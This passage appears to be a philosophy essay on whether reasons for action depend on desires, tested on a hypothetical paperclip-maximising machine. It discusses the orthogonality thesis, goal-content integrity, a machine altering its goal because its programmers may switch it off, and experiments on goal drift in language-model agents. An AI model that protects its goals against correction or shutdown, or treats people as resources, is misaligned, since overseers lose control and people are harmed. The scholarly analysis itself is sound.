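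Julia Markovits, whose argument Brunero examines, turns this comparison around. She says that what people have reason to believe depends almost entirely on what they already believe and on rules for reasoning well from it. So, she argues, we should expect what people have reason to do to depend in the same way on what they already want. She makes an exception for beliefs that come directly from the senses, which she thinks have no counterpart among ends.

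Brunero gives two replies, using the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient who is severely allergic to it. In the first version, she hasn't asked about allergies or read the patient's chart carefully, so nothing she already believes suggests that the drug will harm him. She still seems to have had a strong reason to believe it would, because the evidence was available. If so, her reasons for belief don't depend only on her beliefs.

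In the second version, the doctor is extremely thorough and the allergy is so rare that nobody could have expected it. Here it does sound odd to say that she had a reason to believe the drug would do harm, and Brunero thinks this is mainly because we wouldn't blame her. But we would certainly blame a doctor who knew about the allergy, didn't care, and prescribed the drug anyway. Since lacking a desire doesn't excuse someone the way lacking a belief can, what makes it plausible to tie reasons for belief to a person's beliefs doesn't support tying reasons for action to their desires.

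Markovits would agree that the uncaring doctor has a reason not to prescribe the drug. Drawing on Kant, she thinks that sound reasoning from anyone's ends leads to concern for others. Brunero answers that we would blame the doctor even if sound reasoning from her ends did not lead to such concern. That seems true, but an internalist who accepts Arpaly's condition can blame the doctor for her lack of concern without saying she had a reason not to prescribe the drug. So Brunero's second reply weakens Markovits's argument without showing that there are external reasons.

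Alan Goldman offers another defence of internalism, based on a difference between action and belief. He holds that belief by its nature aims at truth, whereas action aims at satisfying the desire that prompts it. Brunero tests this against a time when he kicked his garage door in frustration after a household repair went wrong, hurting his foot and denting the door. If he acted from a desire to kick the door, the action achieved its aim completely, though he had more reason to walk away. Goldman can reply that action aims at satisfying a person's desires as fully as possible, but it is hard to believe that anyone who kicks a door is aiming at that.

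The comparison with belief therefore removes one objection to external reasons, that nothing could be a reason for people regardless of what they want. But it doesn't show that the wife's unhappiness is such a reason, because the husband could accept that he ought to believe what her note says and still ask why he should do anything about it.

### Reasoning with someone who cannot be moved

Kate Manne argues that it makes no sense to say the husband has a reason if there would never be any point in mentioning it to him. As Brunero presents it, her argument begins with P. F. Strawson's distinction between two attitudes to other people. We can treat someone as a person to reason with, who makes his own decisions, or as an object to manage, cure or get around. Manne holds that a reason for someone to act is a consideration that an ideal adviser would be apt to mention while reasoning with that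 person. Such an adviser knows what could move the husband. If she kept urging something she knew no amount of talk could bring him to accept, she would no longer be reasoning with him. She therefore wouldn't mention it, so on Manne's view it isn't a reason for him.

The natural objection is that a claim can be true even when saying it is useless. The adviser may keep quiet about the wife's unhappiness out of tact, or because she can see that mentioning it would achieve nothing. Brunero admits that this begs the question against Manne, who thinks we understand what a reason is only through the part it plays in reasoning with people. But he points out that her view would have odd results for belief. Someone whom propaganda has made unable to respond to evidence would have no reason to believe what the evidence supports. We would normally say that such a person has the reason but that propaganda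 has stopped them from seeing it.

In his other objection, Brunero accepts Manne's approach but applies it to a different practice, reasoning *about* other people. Two friends might discuss whether a third, Bernie, should go to a certain university, and list the points for and against. They seem to be listing Bernie's reasons, and they don't leave out a point because he would refuse to listen to it. Brunero suggests that considering only what we would say to Bernie is like watching one baseball league and concluding that every pitcher has to bat.

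This is a good objection to Manne, though it helps externalists less than it may seem to. Bernie's friends wouldn't count the sunshine in favour of Los Angeles if they knew that he hated hot weather. They ignore whether he would listen, but they take account of what he is like, as Williams would want. If the husband's wife and his friend discussed whether he should change, they would list her unhappiness first. But an internalist could say that they were listing what would be good about his changing, which Williams never denied.

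Hille Paakkunainen, whom Brunero also discusses, gives internalists a reason to insist on this difference. She doubts that people could do what they ought to do only by luck, however wise and well informed they were. Brunero replies that we already accept something close to this. If a man's drink contains a poison that nobody could detect, he ought not to drink it, and only luck will stop him. Brunero concedes that the cases differ, since the man could decide by deliberating not to drink if someone told him about the poison. The husband in Williams's example already knows that his wife is unhappy. If McDowell is right, he might still come to treat her better *because* she is unhappy, but he would first have to change in a way his own deliberation could not bring about.

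## Whether a reasoner that values only paperclips has missed a reason

The husband's critics can always suspect that he cares about his wife more than he admits. An invented reasoner removes that doubt, because we can stipulate everything that motivates it. Suppose a machine's only final end is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It makes no mistakes about means, predicts accurately, plans decades ahead, and drops any instrumental end as soon as it finds a better way of making clips. It discovers iron ore under a town. Mining the ore in the way that yields the most clips would kill everyone who lives there, and moving them out first would mean fewer clips. Does the machine have a reason to spare them?

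Petersen traces the paperclip example to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom explains why a machine that values only paperclips could be dangerous without hating anyone. Whatever its final goal, it will usually achieve it better with more resources and fewer threats, and people can be both. A more modest goal might not remove the danger. A machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

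### Three verdicts on the town

Williams's test is easy to apply here because the machine's motivational set (S) contains one end, its beliefs are true, and it already knows the relevant facts. We look for a route from wanting paperclips to sparing the town. The townspeople might be useful as miners, or a neighbouring country might bomb the machine's factories in revenge. Either would give it an internal reason to spare them, but the reason would lapse once it had robots to dig and could defend itself. If nothing of this kind is true, Williams has to say that the machine has no reason to spare anyone.

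Williams stressed how much we have to assume to conclude that the patient who refused his medicine had no internal reason to take it. In the paperclip case, the description includes the assumptions, but they are stronger than they look. S includes dispositions as well as ends, so a machine could pursue only paperclips and still be disposed to stop if it pictured one family in the town accurately and vividly. If imagination is part of deliberation, that machine has an internal reason to spare them. To conclude that a machine has no such reason, we have to assume that it has no such disposition.

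Williams can still say that it would be far better if the machine left the town alone, and that people have excellent reasons to stop it. Blaming it would be harder, because it wants nobody's respect, so blame would give it no new motive. Words such as "inconsiderate" may also fit it no better than they fit a tiger.

Parfit and Scanlon would disagree with Williams about the machine's reasons. For Parfit, what the machine values doesn't change what being buried would be like for the townspeople. For Scanlon, if their lives give us a reason to leave the ore alone, the machine has that reason too, even if it doesn't care about them. Scanlon's argument from criticism has less force here, because we may be less sure that a machine can be cruel than that the husband is.

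A Kantian such as Korsgaard can say that the machine has an internal reason to spare the town, because its capacity to reason could lead it to that reason whatever it wants. But the Kantian must then deny either that the machine is flawless or that something that can only find means to its ends is reasoning about what to do.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, mentions a related argument by Alan Gewirth that consistency requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. But the machine needs its own freedom only to make paperclips, so consistency commits it at most to valuing other people's freedom where that also produces paperclips. Gewirth's defenders would have to show that an agent cannot regard itself merely as a means to an end.

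### Unaware, unmoved or irrational

To say that the machine has missed a reason may mean that it is unaware of a fact, as it would be if it thought the houses were empty. But the machine knows how many people live in the town and what the mining would do to them. If it feels nothing, it might still not know what pain is like, just as Paul thinks a human doesn't know what it is like to be a vampire. We could perhaps teach it this by making it able to suffer. It would then probably want its own suffering to stop, so we would have changed its S as well as informed it.

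Or the critic may mean that the machine is *aware but unmoved*. It knows everything about the town that we know, and mines the ore anyway. This is the most natural reading of Parfit's and Scanlon's verdict. Williams can agree that the machine is unmoved, but not that it has therefore missed a reason.

The third charge is that the machine is *irrational*. On the Kantian view it is, because it breaks a standard that applies to all reasoning about action. Other externalists need not make this charge. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) instead describes a machine whose intelligence is unimpaired but which fails to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. That may be true of some machines, but a machine could also ask the question, find nothing it cares about that counts against its goal, and keep making paperclips.

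### Why Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He says "almost" to allow for a few exceptions. For example, a very stupid machine may not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wants to be stupid may soon reduce its own intelligence.

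Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers use the word for something more demanding, and he illustrates this with Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. This man minds pain on a Tuesday while he is having it, and cares about future pain on every other day. But he would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one who feels it, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. Parfit thinks his preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Even if no fully rational being would have certain goals, it doesn't follow that an intelligent being couldn't have them.

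Petersen doubts that the man's planning would be excellent. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the case, in which a character called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to arrange in advance to be forced, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen says she seems to change her final goal twice a week, and Bostrom himself thinks an intelligent agent has reason to prevent such changes.

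This is a good point about Hortense, whose plans conflict with her later wishes. But a strange goal that stays the same need not produce such a conflict, and the paperclip machine has none because it wants paperclips on Tuesdays too. Street also describes a being whose psychology changes every week so that pain doesn't trouble him on Tuesdays, and Petersen grants that this being could coherently ignore future Tuesdays.

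The thesis also doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone without a desire. That view would help Bostrom, because a clever machine could then learn any moral truth and remain unmoved. But he thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong. A belief might have some power to move the machine, but less than its desire for clips. High intelligence might not bring the beliefs that have this power. Or the machine might work so differently from us that it had nothing we could properly call beliefs and desires.

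Armstrong defends a slightly narrower thesis by considering what denying it would involve for a goal such as making paperclips. Anyone who denied it would have to make the very strong claims that a determined human society, with a million years and vast resources, could not build an efficient machine with that goal, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. He adds that they would also have to say that a highly motivated society could not achieve the goal itself. This last point supports his thesis less, because a society could make paperclips for centuries to escape a threat without ever wanting them for their own sake.

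Two recent works argue from existing AI systems. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) presents language models with dilemmas from science fiction and takes their sensible answers as evidence that general intelligence brings common sense with it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models learn human values along with human knowledge, because the text they learn from contains both. He also thinks an intelligence without such values could not work out which of countless possibilities were relevant to its task. His first point may well be right about those models, but Bostrom's thesis is about what kinds of intelligence could exist. Heylighen's second point would apply more widely, but a machine might, like a confidence trickster, learn what people find important without valuing it, and use that knowledge to make paperclips.

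### How a reason could exist and change nothing

Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can therefore still believe in external reasons. Bostrom says there might be objective moral facts that necessarily move anyone who fully understands them. The machine could be very good at planning but still lack whatever ability it takes to understand those facts. Parfit would then be right that the machine had a reason to spare the town, but it would still mine the ore, just as it would if Williams were right.

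*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It says that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that an AI would discover and adopt them. The comparison with mathematics supports discovery better than adoption. The machine will learn any mathematics that helps it make paperclips, and it would use moral truths for the same purpose, perhaps to predict which of its plans would make people fight back.

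Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, goes further and argues that even someone who knows what they ought to do may still have to decide whether to do it. His argument applies to this machine, though he isn't writing about machines. Suppose the machine ought to spare the town, and knows it. We can define another standard, "clip-ought", by which it clip-ought to mine the ore, and it knows that too. It still has to settle which standard to follow, because it *ought* to follow the first but *clip-ought* to follow the second. Clarke-Doane thinks no further fact about the standards will settle this, because we can describe a rival to every such fact. On his view, it is settled by a commitment or an intention, which is not a piece of knowledge.

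An externalist may reply that to conclude that one ought to do something is to settle what to do. This is plausible for people, who seldom reach that conclusion as detached observers. But if the reply is right, the machine's detached knowledge of our standard doesn't amount to concluding that it ought to follow it, and we need to know what would lead it to that conclusion. More information about the town would not. An externalist can accept this and say that reasons aren't meant to guarantee that anyone acts on them. The townspeople would then still have to defend themselves, even if they are right about the machine's reasons.

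### Müller and Cannon's charge, and Häggström's reply

Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is a premise in a well-known argument about the dangers of AI, which Müller and Cannon (2021) set out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses a risk to humanity's existence.

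Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. In the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. A chess program can be superb at choosing moves without being a danger to anyone, because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win more games if it controlled the electricity supply or killed its opponents. But they argue that a machine able to think beyond the board in this way could also ask whether winning at chess was worth the deaths. They make the same point about a machine that plays Go. Defenders of the risk argument expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than its winning. Müller and Cannon find this distinction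 arbitrary.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal. But suppose a machine that values only paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be better than making paperclips. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and while it deliberates, it still values only paperclips. It therefore compares the goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and usually keeps the one it has.

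He also says that when Müller and Cannon call a thought "accessible" to the Go machine, they might mean either that the machine can consider the thought or that it can conclude the thought is true. The machine can certainly consider the thought that keeping promises is better than breaking them. Whether it can conclude that this is true depends on what "better" means. If "better" means "leads to more wins", the thought is false when everything else is equal, so a more intelligent machine will be less likely to accept it. If it means something like "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the machine may agree that the thought is true but not care.

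This answers the charge of arbitrariness. The machine steps back from the board when doing so helps it win, and it wants nothing else that would lead it to step back further. Müller and Cannon rely on the fact that people revise their goals, and say that even someone brought up to value only paperclips could do so. That is probably right, but such a person would still get hungry and lonely, and so would have a great deal to weigh against paperclips. The machine has nothing comparable, whereas Helen tested the idea of a comfortable life against her father, her choir and her memory of the trainees.

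But Häggström assumes that the machine can judge a goal only by a goal it already has. This is one side of Hume's dilemma, and we saw that a standard of reasoning need not be an end. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't use some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than simply to make paperclips. He later admits that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a fixed final goal like simply making paperclips is possible.

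Müller and Cannon consider two ways of repairing the risk argument. Its defenders might say that no goal is better than any other, so a general intelligence would have nothing to discover by reflecting. Müller and Cannon reply that the defenders haven't stated this assumption or argued for it. Häggström rejects it because, although he doubts that there are objective moral truths, he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. The defenders might instead say that a machine could see that its goal was wrong and still have no motive to change it. Müller and Cannon think this raises hard questions, including whether moral insight without motivation is possible. They also say that the defenders would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. That conclusion seems hasty, because a machine that is unmoved by what it knows to be right is one of the cases Bostrom's thesis allows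 for.

Häggström says moral knowledge would make the machine give up its goal only if there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and anyone who learns it has to act on it. The last condition, which philosophers call moral internalism, is a claim about moral knowledge and is different from Williams's claim about reasons. Häggström is sceptical that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out.

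Even if they did hold, the town might not be safe. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality requires us to produce as much pleasure as we can. A machine that learned this might convert people into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested that we might let it have almost the entire universe and keep the Milky Way for ourselves. So a critic who tells the machine that it has an external reason to spare people needs to know both that morality is objective and what it requires.

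### What counts as a paperclip

Petersen thinks deliberation might change the machine's goal after all, because "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't fully specify what counts as a paperclip. It leaves open whether to count staples, clips only 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they would snap if anyone used them, or ordinary clips in a world with no paper and nobody to use it. Showing the machine a sample and telling it to make more things like that doesn't help, because it then has to work out which similarities matter. Nobody could answer all these questions in a program beforehand, so the machine will have to specify its goal by reasoning. Petersen thinks it will look for the interpretation that best fits everything else it believes and aims at.

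Bostrom has discussed a design that would reason in roughly this way. The machine would give each possible version of its goal a probability of being the right one and choose the action that did best on average. Suppose it has enough steel for 1,000 tiny paperclips or 300 ordinary ones. The tiny ones are too small to hold paper, so they count only if the right shape is enough, while the ordinary ones count either way.

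At first the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the claim that shape is enough. The tiny clips are then worth 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 expected clips, against 300 for the ordinary ones, so it plans to make the tiny ones. Then it reads about what people do with paperclips and lowers the probability to 0.2. The tiny clips are now worth 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 expected clips, so it makes the 300 ordinary ones instead. Its choice changes when the probability falls below 0.3.

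This may be only a change of belief, although it looks like a change of goal. If "paperclip" always had a definite meaning for the machine, such as whatever its designers meant by the word, then the machine has learned something about the goal it already had. Similarly, the man who wanted gin chose differently when he learned that the bottle contained petrol, but he did not acquire a new end.

Suppose instead that nothing had settled what would count as a paperclip until the machine settled it by looking for the best fit. Then its wish for the clips to be usable does better on the test for a new final end, because the wish was not in S before and it ranks ordinary clips above tiny ones, which the vague goal did not. But if the machine wants clips to be usable only because that is what makes them clips, it would stop wanting this as soon as it stopped wanting clips. The end would then be a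 constitutive one, as the jazz club was for someone who wanted an entertaining evening. The numbers are the same on either account, so we can't use them to decide which is right.

A machine that wants usable clips would, as Petersen says, be much less threatening, because a clip is useful only if there is paper and someone to clip it. This gives the machine a reason to keep some people alive, but not yet a reason to care what happens to them. It could keep a few thousand clerks busy with paper and kill the rest of the town.

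Petersen's argument goes beyond usable clips. He argues that a machine with a coherent plan has to care whether its future selves carry out that plan. Because software can copy itself and alter its copies, the machine will see no sharp line between a future self and a distinct descendant. In the same way, he argues, it will see itself as continuing the plans of those who came before it, including its designers, who wanted clips for holding paper. One designer may have been a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her first employer, but her goals also grew out of other people's. Since there is no sharp line between agents anywhere, the machine has to make its goal cohere with everyone's. Petersen thinks that this kind of reasoning is plausibly ethical reasoning itself.

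The argument is weakest in its step from the machine's descendants to its designers. The machine cares what its descendants do because they will either make paperclips or fail to. Its designers' wishes explain how it came to want paperclips, and may be good evidence of what they meant by "paperclip", but it doesn't follow that it must want what they wanted. A son who understands that his parents had him so that someone would take over the farm can still become a dentist. Coherence also requires the machine to reconcile only its own beliefs and goals, and it can have correct beliefs about other people's goals without adopting them.

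Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. He also concedes that his argument fails if a machine can have a simple goal that needs no interpreting. Perhaps someone could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy, the shape and the permitted range of sizes. He says "we would still be in serious trouble" if wanting as many of those paperclips as possible were enough to get a superintelligence going.

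### When the machine would change its goal

Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to protect its final goals *goal-content integrity*. If the machine still has the goal of making paperclips next year, it will probably make more of them then, so it has an instrumental reason to keep that goal now. The argument covers only final goals, so the machine will still stop mining iron if it finds a better metal.

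He allows four kinds of exception:

- Other agents may be able to see what the machine wants. If nobody will trade with it because it would break its word, it may do better to make keeping its word a final goal and let them check that it has.
- Others may have preferences about its goals, and it may gain by satisfying or frustrating them.
- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion moves. Our machine has no such goal, but many people do.
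- Part of its goal may cost more to store than it is worth. A machine that also cared about clips made of some metal it will almost certainly never find might delete that part to save memory.

He adds that people sometimes knowingly change what they want, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one and expects to love the child. Bostrom suggests that Nadia, similarly, may already want to become someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake, or may want a life that requires this change.

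Häggström gives an example of the second exception. A far more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip machine and can read its code. It offers to build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine rewrites its goal and helps preserve ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The machine works out that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

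*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a machine that values only paperclips and whose programmers may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would have no motive to keep the promise once it was powerful. So it changes its goal to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, and later makes its code easier to read so that they can see the change. Miller and colleagues think a machine would do this only if it cared how others treated it, if they could at least partly observe its goal, and if it expected the change to serve its *old* goal. A machine that no one could threaten would keep its goal. Miller and colleagues therefore reject a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment, but accept a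 weaker form, on which there is *some* environment where the two can go together.

The machine that accepts the mountain of clips acquires a new final end. It never cared about ecosystems before, it will go on caring about them after the wish for clips has gone, and it no longer ranks forests by their iron. It also reasoned soundly to the decision to change. But its reason for changing was of the wrong kind, like Kate's reason to love opera when her aunt promised her a house. And it came to care by editing its own code, which is closer to taking a pill than to concluding that it should care.

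Goal-content integrity also affects whether the machine should reflect on its goal at all. Suppose it would make 1,000 clips without reflecting. If it thinks about what paperclips are for, it will design better ones and make 5% more, or 1,050. But there is a chance, *p*, that this reflection will lead it to give up clip-making. Its expected output if it reflects is 1,050 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 1,000 only if *p* is below about 4.8%. It should therefore reflect if *p* is 4%, which gives an expected 1,008 clips, but not if *p* is 5%, which gives 997.5.

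On Williams's test, the machine has an internal reason to spare the town if there is a sound deliberative route from S to sparing it, whether or not the machine has any reason to take that route. If such a route exists but starting on it carries a 5% risk to the paperclips, internalists get the odd result that the machine has an internal reason to spare the town and a good internal reason never to find this out. People can be in the same position. A man with a mortgage may suspect that he would resign if he thought hard about his job, and the mortgage gives him a reason not to think about it.

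*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that means-end rationality doesn't require the machine to protect its goal. The machine would be irrational in this way only if it failed to take the means to a goal it has. Before it gives up paperclips, it may be doing everything it should to make them, and afterward they are no longer its goal, so not making them isn't a failure of this kind. In an online post with the same title, an author of the paper adds that an agent who thinks some act wrong might have a reason not to become someone who would do it. But the usual argument for goal preservation can't rely on this, because it doesn't assume there are moral truths.

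The point about timing seems right if the goal simply vanishes. It is less convincing if the machine decides on Monday to do something that will change its goal on Tuesday, because on Monday it still wants clips, and by that standard it has chosen badly. In any case, the paper concludes only that the machine may drop its goal without being irrational. The machine would still need a motive to do so, and as we have described it, only the prospect of more clips motivates it.

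### What experiments with language models have tested

Researchers have begun to test whether language models keep the goals that people give them. *Technical Report* (2025) describes agents that were instructed to pursue one goal, such as making profits, and then pressured to pursue another, such as reducing emissions. All of them drifted to some extent, though less when the instructions strongly emphasized the original goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most of the newer models kept to their goal under similar pressure while trading stocks for an imaginary hedge fund, but they often drifted after being shown the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Neither experiment bears directly on the paperclip machine, because both tested the effect of pressure to pursue another goal rather than of arguments that the original goal wasn't worth having.

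Other experiments use arguments, but they try to change opinions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) shows models persuasive arguments for different answers to moral dilemmas and records whether they change their answers. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) has one agent try to change another's view of a moral problem. In one version, the persuader finds out what the other agent values and presents its own view as consistent with those values. Williams would expect an adviser to proceed this way, but the persuader is still trying to change the agent's judgement about a problem, not something the agent pursues.

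*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) comes closer. Agents with assigned values debate each other, and each has to say whether the discussion warrants a deeper examination of its own values. But the instructions also require each agent to stay true to its character's background and values, so an agent that reports a change in its values may only be playing its character well. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) raises a similar problem about models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Some of the values they state hardly change, but their behaviour could still change.

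A better test would give an agent a goal, such as making paperclips, and then offer it an argument that the goal isn't worth pursuing, without supplying a rival goal. The experimenters would then remove the argument and watch what the agent did when nobody was asking about its values. Even if it stopped making paperclips, they would still have to find out whether the argument had given it a new end or had appealed to something it had already learned to care about from human writing.
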